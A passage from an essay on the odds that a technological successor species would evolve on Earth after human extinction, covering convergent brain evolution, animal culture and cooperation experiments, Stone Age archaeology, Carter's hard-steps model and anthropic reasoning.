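Most of the argument concerns the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. In mammals, much of it forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, many of them in the dorsal ventricular ridge. Anatomists once took this as a sign that birds acted mainly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped the connections in the ridge and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few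 decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

Three papers that *Science* published together in February 2025 brought new methods to this dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied chicks, mice and geckos. To find out when each type of neuron formed, they injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels new cells. They followed a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to the rest of the brain.

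The receiving neurons formed first in the chick's ridge, but after other neurons in the mouse's neocortex. The circuits also grew from different regions of the embryo, as Puelles had found. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that birds and mammals had evolved similar circuits independently. Their results for the gecko were more mixed, since one of its circuits developed in the mammalian order and another in the order of the chick's ridge.

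Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, measured which genes were active in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Most inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, matched across the three animals. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, matched well in the hippocampus but had diverged in most other areas. Zaremba and colleagues also found that excitatory neurons in two parts of the chicken brain become nearly identical in the adult, even though they develop from different regions of the embryo. Similar cells therefore do not always have the same origin, which weakens arguments for shared ancestry that rely on adult brains alone.

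*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for inheritance. Hecker and colleagues trained deep learning models on chicken, mouse and human data to recognise a cell's type from enhancers alone, which are stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. They then tested the mouse and human models on chicken DNA. The models recognised the supporting cells of the chicken brain almost perfectly. Inhibitory neurons were also very similar across species, while excitatory neurons varied. Among the excitatory neurons, those in a chicken region called the mesopallium most closely matched those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, a resemblance that Zaremba and colleagues also found.

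Specialists disagree about what this means for the old dispute. According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thinks the results fit Karten's view better. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that inherited circuits must grow from the same region of the embryo by the same steps. Other researchers would count two cells as inherited from a common ancestor if the same genes are active in both, wherever in the embryo they come from.

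A reasonable reading is that birds and mammals inherited many of the same parts and then assembled them differently. For estimating r, this is nearly as good as fully independent evolution, since any surviving vertebrate would have those parts too. The shared inheritance matters more for estimates about aliens, which would lack those parts, so the octopus and the cuttlefish are better evidence there than the crow.

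The brain studies also have less to do with high intelligence than the headlines suggested. All three used chickens, which have these circuits but don't plan like ravens. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced sensory circuits, whereas planning relies more on areas that combine many kinds of information. *Conscious birds* notes that birds have cortex-like layers and columns only in their sensory areas. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists features that may matter more for complex thought, including large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine information and a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Birds and mammals appear to have evolved these features separately as well.

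### From solving problems to building technology

The evidence makes it likely that good problem-solving evolves repeatedly among vertebrates. The evidence for invertebrates is weaker, though cuttlefish memory is hard to dismiss. Repeated evolution matters for r mainly if a catastrophe killed the clever animals along with humans, because otherwise problem-solving would not have to evolve again.

We can write r as the chance that clever animals exist after the catastrophe, multiplied by q, the chance that some of their descendants build a lasting civilisation. Suppose a disaster killed every bird and mammal but left lizards and fish, and the evidence for convergence raised the first chance from 0.5 to 0.9. Then r would rise from 0.4 to 0.72 if q is 0.8, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 if q is 0.1. If apes and crows survived, the first chance would already be close to 1, so r would be about equal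 to q.

The animal experiments provide little evidence about q, and that evidence is discouraging. If Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin are right that the crow family inherited the basis for tool use from a common ancestor, crows have had it for many millions of years without getting much beyond hooks and sticks. Natural selection doesn't favour going further, because a crow that can pull a grub out of a log gains nothing from being slightly closer to metalworking, and a larger brain uses more energy. Powell makes the general point that no trait is fitter in every environment, so there is no constant selection pressure towards greater intelligence.

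Many clever animals also have bodies or lives that limit what they can do with their intelligence. Dolphins have no hands and cannot light a fire under water. Most octopuses live only a year or two and die before they could teach their young. Apes have none of these limits, yet wild chimpanzees still use simple tools of wood and stone. Powell does not believe that humans are smarter than dolphins, and attributes the difference to cumulative culture, which lets each generation improve on what the last one learned.

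## Have large-scale cooperation and cumulative culture evolved more than once?

Powell believes that cumulative culture separates humans from dolphins. If he is right, then q, the chance that clever animals' descendants build a civilisation, depends on how animals live together and what they learn from one another, as well as on how well they solve problems. Group living, large-scale cooperation and cumulative culture are easy to confuse because humans have all three. Animals live in groups when they merely stay near each other, as wildebeest do. They cooperate when they put effort into work that benefits others. Cumulative culture, in the strict sense, produces skills that no individual could have invented alone.

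| Trait | How often it has evolved | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Group living | Too often to count | Shoals of fish, flocks of birds, herds of antelope |
| Colonies in which most members work instead of breeding | Roughly 12 to 20 times | Ants, termites, some bees and wasps, mole-rats |
| Cooperation among large numbers of strangers | Once, as far as anyone knows | Humans |
| Simple culture | Many times | Whale songs, the migration routes of sheep and cranes |
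| Cumulative culture beyond what an individual could invent | Once, or a few times among close relatives | Humans, Neanderthals |

### Cooperation within families and among strangers

Biologists call a colony eusocial if a few members breed and the rest work for them, often without ever breeding. Eusociality evolved separately in ants, termites, several groups of bees and wasps, and a few beetles, aphids and shrimps. Among mammals, naked mole-rats and Damaraland mole-rats live underground in colonies with a single breeding female. Most of their workers never breed, though they are not permanently sterile. Milder forms are common. Meerkats and African wild dogs help to raise young that are not their own, as do about 9 per cent of bird species.

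The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s why this can evolve. A gene that makes an animal help others will spread if

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper,

with benefit and cost both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Most eusocial insects probably descend from families in which the mother had a single mate. Raising a brother or sister there did as much for a worker's genes, on average, as raising a son or daughter. Between strangers relatedness is close to zero, and under this rule no benefit is large enough.

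Large-scale human cooperation therefore needs another explanation. Factory workers are mostly unrelated, and each can have children. They cooperate because they expect something in return, care about their reputations or fear punishment. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) discusses a list of "major transitions", in which individuals that once reproduced alone become parts of a larger unit. The eusociality of naked mole-rats qualifies, but human society does not. The many origins of eusociality show that cooperation evolves readily within families, but they are much weaker evidence about cooperation among strangers.

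In the Mindscape interview (transcript on Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe), Powell draws a closer parallel between insects and humans, arguing that ants and bees have something like social norms. Ordinary members of the colony enforce the rules against everyone else. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid. Low-ranking chimpanzees rarely hold their whole group to a rule in this way. Instead, a dominant chimpanzee coerces the others until an alliance overthrows him. If Powell is right, insects and humans solved the problem of cheating separately, with very different brains.

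Carroll objected that ants simply follow instinct. Powell replied that what matters is a rule's function, regardless of whether genes or learning produce it. That is a fair reply about why cooperation lasts. The difference between instinct and learning matters more for a technological successor, because most insect rules concern breeding and change only as the insects evolve. Powell acknowledges that humans can learn new rules for new kinds of work.

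Cooperation among strangers may also have made cumulative culture possible. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) points out that hunter-gatherers live and work with many people outside their families and often move between camps. An invention can therefore spread far beyond the family that made it. The paper argues that accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to this way of life. If this is right, a species that learned to cooperate with strangers would be more likely to develop cumulative culture, so cooperation and cumulative culture are not independent obstacles.

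### How far animals can build on what others know

Simple culture is widespread among animals. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* lists things that animals learn from each other: migration routes in bighorn sheep and whooping cranes, dialects in sparrows and humpback whales, and even mating preferences in fruit flies.

Some of these traditions also improve. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within ten years macaques were dipping them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging pools where they could wash food out of sight of thieves. Homing pigeons that flew in pairs found better routes when researchers kept replacing one of the birds. But a clever macaque or pigeon could in principle have reached the same result alone. Many researchers therefore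 held that only humans could learn from others what they could never have worked out for themselves.

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged this view. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box with sugar solution under a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box.

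The researchers could train bees to do it only by putting an extra reward under the blue tab and then gradually removing it. They paired these trained bees with 15 untrained ones, which watched for up to 13 hours. Five of the 15 learned the whole sequence without a reward for the first step. All five had watched a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Another five had watched demonstrators that pushed the tabs separately, and none of them succeeded. The successful bees may therefore have learned something closer to one action than to a two-stage plan. Bridges and colleagues also accept that one bee in a million might solve the box on its own.

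The chimpanzee experiment used a harder task and more natural conditions. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, placed a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups, 66 animals in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. The machine released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. No chimpanzee worked this out in three months, even with about 75 balls lying nearby, although each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts.

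The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts from close by, and the order in which they learned fitted who had watched whom. Watching was often not enough, and one chimpanzee saw 289 successes without ever learning the skill. The result is hard to reconcile with the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which holds that apes reinvent their neighbours' techniques rather than copy them. Its defenders can answer that three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life.

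Copying also has limits. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that none of four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary learned to make and use sharp stone flakes, even with six different kinds of help.

In both of the 2024 experiments, humans devised the skill. The animals could learn something they could not have discovered on their own, which is one requirement for cumulative culture, but neither study tested whether another animal would then improve the skill and pass it on. Wild bumblebees in temperate regions would have little chance to do so, because their colonies die each year and the young queens start new ones with little knowledge from the old.

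### Does animal culture stop growing?

According to Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman think human culture is unique because it is "open-ended", meaning that it can keep growing without reaching a limit. They accept that animal culture also accumulates, so they think researchers who focus on accumulation have been looking for the wrong difference. A young leafcutter queen, for instance, takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to found a new colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind.

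Morgan attributes the limit to how animals think. Making breakfast involves smaller goals, such as finding a pot and heating it, and each of those has its own steps. If an animal cannot imagine goals within goals, or remember long sequences, its traditions will stop developing once they become complex enough to require those abilities. The trained bees fit this description well. The chimpanzees managed a longer sequence, but it was still short compared with most human recipes.

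Other researchers see a difference of degree. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025) describes the main differences as how behaviour is copied and how often and how quickly new behaviour appears and spreads. A theoretical study by Denton and colleagues, summarised in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, suggests that several barriers together keep cumulative culture rare despite its advantages. A lineage that overcame only one of them might gain very little.

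Morgan's explanation conflicts with Powell's. If animals lack a way of thinking that humans have, the obstacle is partly brainpower, and selection for slightly longer sequences might gradually remove it. Powell thinks a species can have all the necessary mental abilities and still not develop cumulative culture.

### Were humans ready long before their culture took off?

Powell's evidence is that early humans had language, morality, imitation and close cooperation for hundreds of thousands of years, possibly more than a million, before their culture began to accumulate strongly. For 99 per cent of their existence, Powell says, humans affected their surroundings about as much as other social predators did. Powell adds that the breeding population may have fallen to about 2,000 around the time of the Toba eruption, more than 70,000 years ago, and then stayed near 20,000 for tens of thousands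 of years. Other scientists dispute Toba's role, but a species that small could have died out before its culture accumulated much.

Powell also thinks cumulative culture needed perhaps 30 or 40 separate adaptations, many of which evolved for unrelated reasons. Walking upright, for example, evolved because it was an efficient way to travel. It also freed the hands, but human ancestors made little use of their freed hands for millions of years. If 30 adaptations were all necessary and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of evolving, the chance of getting them all would be about one in 800.

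The archaeological record supports only part of this argument. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make ancient stone tools. For comparison, they used the tools of other primates, the efforts of modern beginners and stones broken at random to estimate what toolmakers could achieve without cumulative culture. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the counts.

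| Period | Steps needed to make a tool | Compared with toolmaking without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Well above it |

Cumulative culture therefore seems to be about twice as old as *Homo sapiens*, which appeared roughly 300,000 years ago. If human history goes back a million years, Powell's figure of 99 per cent fits the start of farming, about 10,000 years ago, but not the start of cumulative culture. There was a long delay, but much of it came after skills had begun to accumulate.

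The mental abilities may not have been complete at the start of that delay either. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) examined 103 Stone Age skills and customs, including toolmaking, burial and seafaring, and judged the simplest form of teaching that could have sustained each. They concluded that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words, by 600,000 years ago, but that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. The scores rest on expert judgement, and Colagè and d'Errico changed about 12 per cent of them after comments from outside specialists. Still, if modern language developed that late, people cannot have had it for a million years without using it.

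A lack of surviving symbolic objects is also weak evidence that a population lacked culture. Colagè and d'Errico cite research by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, whose symbolic life is as rich as anyone's but leaves few lasting traces. Ancient culture may therefore have been richer than it looks. But poor preservation probably does not explain everything, since Kelly, Mackie and Kandel concluded that the increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real.

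Population may account for some of the remaining delay. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* describes theories and experiments in which population size and contact between groups affect how many inventions survive. If twenty people know how to make a glue and a bad winter kills them, the skill is lost unless a neighbouring group has learned it. If this explanation is correct, Powell is right that capable people can go a very long time without much technological progress, but the later acceleration needed more people and more contact rather than another improbable mutation, and many species could eventually reach that point if they avoided extinction.

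The necessary adaptations may not have been independent, which undermines the one-in-800 calculation. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews how tools and bodies changed each other. Cutting and pounding food made it easier to chew, so human ancestors could evolve smaller teeth, which made them more dependent on tools. By 1.42 million years ago, a few hundred thousand years after the first hand-axes, a bone in the hand of *Homo erectus* had a projection that steadied the grip. Key cannot tell whether the hand made the tools possible or the tools favoured the evolution of such a hand, but in either case one adaptation made others more likely.

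### Did Neanderthals get there separately?

Hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, are the nearest thing to a repeat of human evolution. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among them, and that *Homo sapiens* then took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate because they made complex tools and glues, controlled fire and survived in cold climates until about 40,000 years ago.

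The ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours roughly 500,000 to 800,000 years ago, and Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture falls in the middle of that range. Arizona State University reports that it may have begun before the split. If so, Neanderthals and modern humans inherited it from the same ancestors and count as one origin, like the tool-using crows. The two populations also interbred, so they could have learned from each other later. What Neanderthals added after the split is better evidence for the narrower claim that a culture tends to keep accumulating once it has started.

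Earlier toolmaking is no better evidence of repeated invention. Key counts up to 15 hominin species that lived during the Oldowan, the period of simple stone flakes that began about 2.9 million years ago. Several of them probably made tools. But in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that toolmaking was lost and reinvented. The species could have inherited toolmaking or learned it from their neighbours.

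*Paranthropus*, one of these species, also provides evidence that cumulative culture does not evolve easily. Archaeologists found teeth from this heavy-jawed side branch of the human family with the oldest Oldowan tools. It walked upright, had capable hands and survived for well over a million years after those tools were made, but it died out with no sign of cumulative culture.

Even if Neanderthals developed cumulative culture separately, they started with the brain, hands and tools of earlier *Homo*. Human extinction would leave no hominins, so a chimpanzee lineage would have to evolve much of what Neanderthals and humans inherited, and a crow lineage would need a substitute for hands.

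### The most likely bottleneck

Sustained cumulative culture is the best candidate for the difficult stage. Group living and cooperation within families have evolved too often to be serious obstacles. Bees and chimpanzees also learn from others, so learning from others is probably not the main difficulty. Large-scale cooperation among strangers is as rare as cumulative culture, but hunter-gatherer life suggests that the two developed together, so treating them as separate bottlenecks would probably count the same difficulty twice.

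An unlikely evolutionary step can still happen if enough time remains. If a lineage of clever, social animals had a 1 per cent chance of developing cumulative culture in any million years, its chance over 100 million years would be about 63 per cent. If the chance were one in ten thousand per million years, the total would be only about 1 per cent.

The other great apes provide little help in choosing between these rates. The branches leading to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans total about 30 million years without producing cumulative culture. The probability of that is 74 per cent at the higher rate and close to 100 per cent at the lower one, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. The count must exclude human ancestors, because nobody would be asking the question if they had not developed cumulative culture.

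## What does it show that technological civilisation arose only once?

Anyone who studies the history of life belongs to a technological species, so the history they study must include at least one, however unlikely one was to evolve.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts a debate between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr thought the chance of evolving high intelligence was very low, because only humans had done so among the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth. Sagan replied that many unlikely paths to intelligence could together make it probable. Mayr's count is compatible with either view, because if each species had a one in 50 billion chance, a planet with 50 billion species would still produce one intelligent species on average.

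The physicist Brandon Carter explained the problem with a mousetrap. Suppose that grain is disappearing from a barn, and the thieves are either mostly mice or almost all rats. You set a trap and catch a mouse. If the trap is too small to catch a rat, this is little evidence that the thieves are mostly mice, because you would probably have caught a mouse either way. Similarly, we were bound to find intelligent life on our own planet, whether such life is common or extremely rare. This is an *observer selection effect*, because only planets where observers evolved have anyone to examine the record.

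### Carter's argument from timing

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that the date of our arrival is still informative. Evolution took roughly 4 billion years to produce a civilisation on Earth. Carter took the time available to be the Sun's total period of steady burning, about 10 billion years. It is surprising that these figures are so close, because nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution, which depends on genes and environments, to the life of a star, which depends on gravity and nuclear fuel.

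Let T be the average time that evolution would need to produce a civilisation on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable for ever. Let L be the time for which it actually stays habitable. There are three possibilities:

- **T is much shorter than L.** Civilisation should then appear early in a planet's life. Humans appeared about halfway through, and Carter found it hard to think of a reason for so long a delay.
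- **T is about equal to L.** This fits the date, but it requires a coincidence between two unrelated quantities.
- **T is much longer than L.** Most planets then never produce a civilisation. On the few that do, it has to appear before time runs out, but it is unlikely to appear very early. Observers would therefore find that their arrival had taken a large part of L, as we do.

Carter chose the last possibility and concluded that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare. His argument depends on the selection effect, because without it a T much longer than L would seem to conflict with our existence.

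### Counting the hard steps

A *hard step* is an evolutionary change needed for technological life whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose that such a step has the same small chance λ of happening each year. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. If n such steps are all necessary, their chances multiply, giving

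P ≈ (λt)ⁿ.

If the steps have to happen in a particular order, only one of the n! possible orders will do, so we divide the chance of success by n!. That makes success less likely, but the chance still grows with time as tⁿ.

With n hard steps, halving the available time therefore divides the chance of success by 2ⁿ. If there is one hard step, half of all successes come in the second half of a planet's habitable life, and if there are five, 97 per cent do. On average, success comes after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable time L, which leaves L/(n + 1) remaining.

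The time remaining is thus a clue to the number of hard steps. In 1983 Carter expected Earth to stay habitable for about as long again as it had already existed, which fitted only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". The small number surprised him, since human ancestry seems to contain dozens of important advances. He concluded that many of them, such as the placenta, were probably unnecessary for civilisation, and that egg-laying animals could have built one.

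Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot in about a billion years. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) therefore raised Carter's estimate to between four and eight hard steps, with five or six fitting best. His six candidates were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, large multicellular animals and humans. Under the model, hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through time, and the gaps between the dated candidates are similar, at about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years.

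We can learn almost nothing from the dates about how hard each step was. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. People each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. The three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in the successful attempts each takes about a quarter of an hour. The same would be true of a lock that normally took a million years. Likewise, a last step that usually takes ten times Earth's lifetime would leave much the same dates as one that takes a billion times as long.

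### Estimating the odds from the dates

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took four steps as given and asked how hard they were. They considered the origins of life (at least 3.5 billion years ago, perhaps 4.1 billion), eukaryotes (about 1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (at least 1.2 billion), and human language and intelligence (roughly the present). They assumed that Earth would stop supporting complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

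They needed a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned before looking at the dates. Nobody knows even roughly how long these transitions take on average, so they treated every power of ten as equally likely, from a few minutes, the time a fast bacterium needs to divide, to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a planet where every transition had happened in time.

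| Transitions included | Probability, before using the dates, that Earth had more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence | The same after using the dates | Probability, after using the dates, that the chance was more than one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

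The dates rule out very fast transitions, which would have happened sooner, but not very slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that only the prior determines how much weight the longest waiting times receive. If the prior ruled out an average wait of more than about 16 billion years for any of three transitions, there would be an even chance that Earth's odds were better than 1 per cent. They consider that limit unrealistically low.

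Their reasons for allowing very long times are strongest for the origin of life. Before anything could reproduce, natural selection could not preserve partial successes, so the right combination of molecules might have had to come together by luck. They suggest language might also have needed a rare combination. On one theory, human language depends on an operation that joins two items into a unit, which can then be joined to others. If that ability needed several mutations that were useless separately, selection could not have assembled them one at a time. But others argue that language improved gradually under selection, much as the eye did. Ancient toolmaking improved in steps, which fits the gradual account better, though tools are only indirect evidence about language.

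The last transition in this model also covers a very long period, from sexual reproduction more than a billion years ago to humans. It includes the origin of animals, backbones, life on land and large brains. Even if the whole transition was extremely unlikely, the final part might have been easy.

### Was Earth ready any earlier?

Carter rejected a short T because he could see no reason for a long delay. In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright propose that the delay occurred because Earth could not have supported humans for most of its history.

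The main obstacle was oxygen. Mills and colleagues estimate that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, based on the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 per cent of its history. Open fires need nearly 88 per cent of today's level. Animals and other eukaryotes need far less, but the air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago. Each candidate step may have happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, without extraordinary luck.

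This explanation works only if the rise in oxygen was itself likely. Mills and colleagues think photosynthesis may have made it inevitable, given enough time. If the rise was a lucky accident, hard steps would remain, but some of them would be geological. Carter had already considered the objection in 2007 and replied that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise could be the result of one of the hard steps. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, found that several models of how oxygen built up could account for our late arrival.

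Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of this idea. In their model, vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land. This assumption made faster transitions much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. The prior again allowed very long waiting times, which a single success could not rule out.

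Mills and colleagues offer astronomers a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, though they "do not claim to have successfully falsified" that model. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets, the steps leading up to them were probably not hard. That finding would not show whether animals on those planets usually go on to build radio telescopes.

As a rough calculation, suppose the period suitable for humans began only 400 million years ago and will last another billion years. Humans then arrived 29 per cent of the way through it. If one hard step had to happen within that period, 29 per cent of successful planets would succeed this early. With two hard steps the figure is 8 per cent, and with three it is about 2 per cent. Several hard steps since then are therefore unlikely. But our arrival date is only weak evidence about whether there was one hard step or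 none. Even if we choose the waiting time that fits best, an easy step makes that date only about 1.3 times as likely as a hard one does.

### Why a single origin need not mean a difficult one

The hard-steps model also relies on the fact that the candidate steps seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues describe several ways an innovation that evolves easily could still arise only once, or appear to have done so.

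One explanation is that the evidence of other origins has disappeared. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tested this in 2006 by comparing innovations that seem to be unique with others that evolved repeatedly. He found that the seemingly unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old. He also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some sea snails use to attack prey. Among groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out, and after a billion years there may be no trace of them. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij concluded that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life.

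The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how this could happen. Plants and algae photosynthesise with structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. But *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, almost nobody would suspect that it had happened twice.

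Vermeij's dates do not prove that early innovations were easy, since hard steps might also be concentrated in the distant past. Lost evidence is a less convincing explanation for the apparent uniqueness of technology than for that of early cells. Mills and colleagues point out that an industrial civilisation tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no recognisable traces, but there is no positive evidence that one existed.

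Another possibility is that the first lineage to evolve an innovation prevents others from evolving it. Organisms have evolved the ability to live on light twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a different pigment called retinal. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) argues that these two systems then left so few opportunities that later ones could not compete. A newcomer starts with a crude version and has to survive against rivals that have had millions of years to improve theirs. So even if an innovation evolved only twice in billions of years, it need not have been difficult to evolve.

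Humans may block rivals in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have caused mass extinctions and are firmly established as the dominant tool-users. Even if chimpanzees could evolve into a technological species in ten million years, they are unlikely to do so while humans control their habitat. If this is why we have no rivals, human extinction would remove the obstacle.

It cannot explain why no civilisation appeared before humans, when nobody held that position. But selection affects this observation too. If reptiles had built a lasting civilisation 100 million years ago, mammals would probably never have had the chance to build one. The first civilisation on any planet will always find no predecessors. Civilisation's late arrival on Earth is more informative, but as the calculation above showed, it is weak evidence about a single step.

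An innovation can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later filled the air with oxygen, so life could not begin in the same way again. Similarly, if humans wiped out the other hominins, and go on to wipe out apes and elephants before dying out themselves, the species closest to developing technology will be gone, which makes a successor less likely. The fact that technological civilisation arose only once is therefore compatible with either a high or a low chance of a successor, even if technology was never especially hard to evolve.

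### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

In Carter's argument, our existence is no evidence about how common civilisations are. Some philosophers disagree. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to introduce two rules that they compare. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

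Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that actually exists. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because somebody would be waking up either way. If you learn you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes about 99 per cent likely, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails.

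Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails therefore starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely.

The choice between self-sampling and self-indication strongly affects estimates of how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose you think it equally likely that 90 per cent of planets with clever animals produce a civilisation, or that only one in a thousand do. Under self-sampling, the existence of human civilisation leaves the odds even, since every civilisation finds that its own planet succeeded. Under self-indication, the 90 per cent hypothesis becomes 900 times as likely as the other, because it implies 900 times as many civilisations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that self-indication would greatly undermine their conclusion.

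Self-indication does not favour the easiest possible evolution of civilisations, though, because it counts only observers with the same evidence as ours, including a late arrival and no sign of aliens. If civilisations appeared quickly everywhere, few observers would have that evidence.

The rule also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. It requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that the rule could favour a bizarre theory simply because it implies enough observers, for example a theory on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". These are good reasons not to rely on self-indication alone, but philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Someone who gives both rules some weight should be somewhat more optimistic about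 a successor than Carter's reasoning alone suggests.

Under self-sampling, convergence remains good evidence. Our existence guarantees that each trait necessary for it evolved at least once, among our own ancestors, but not that crows or octopuses would also become good at solving problems. Their abilities are therefore evidence that such intelligence evolves easily from simple animals. Traits they inherited from an ancestor shared with humans, such as neurons, do not provide this evidence.

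### Early steps and late steps

These arguments are mostly about how often civilisations arise on planets that start with no life. Any hard steps before the first mammals make alien civilisations rare, but they do not hinder a successor species on Earth, because the surviving animals have already passed them.

Suppose a technological civilisation requires five steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening in the time available. A lifeless planet then has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of producing a civilisation. If humans die out and other mammals survive, only the last step is missing, and the chance is one in a thousand. Now suppose the last step is easy but the other four are unchanged. The lifeless planet still has only about a one in a trillion chance, so aliens remain extremely rare, but a successor on Earth becomes likely.

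What has to evolve again depends on what the catastrophe leaves alive. The table uses Mills and colleagues' working list of five candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans.

| What survives | Candidate hard steps still to pass |
|---|---|
| Apes, crows and other clever animals | Technological intelligence |
| Only simple animals | Technological intelligence, after large brains have evolved again |
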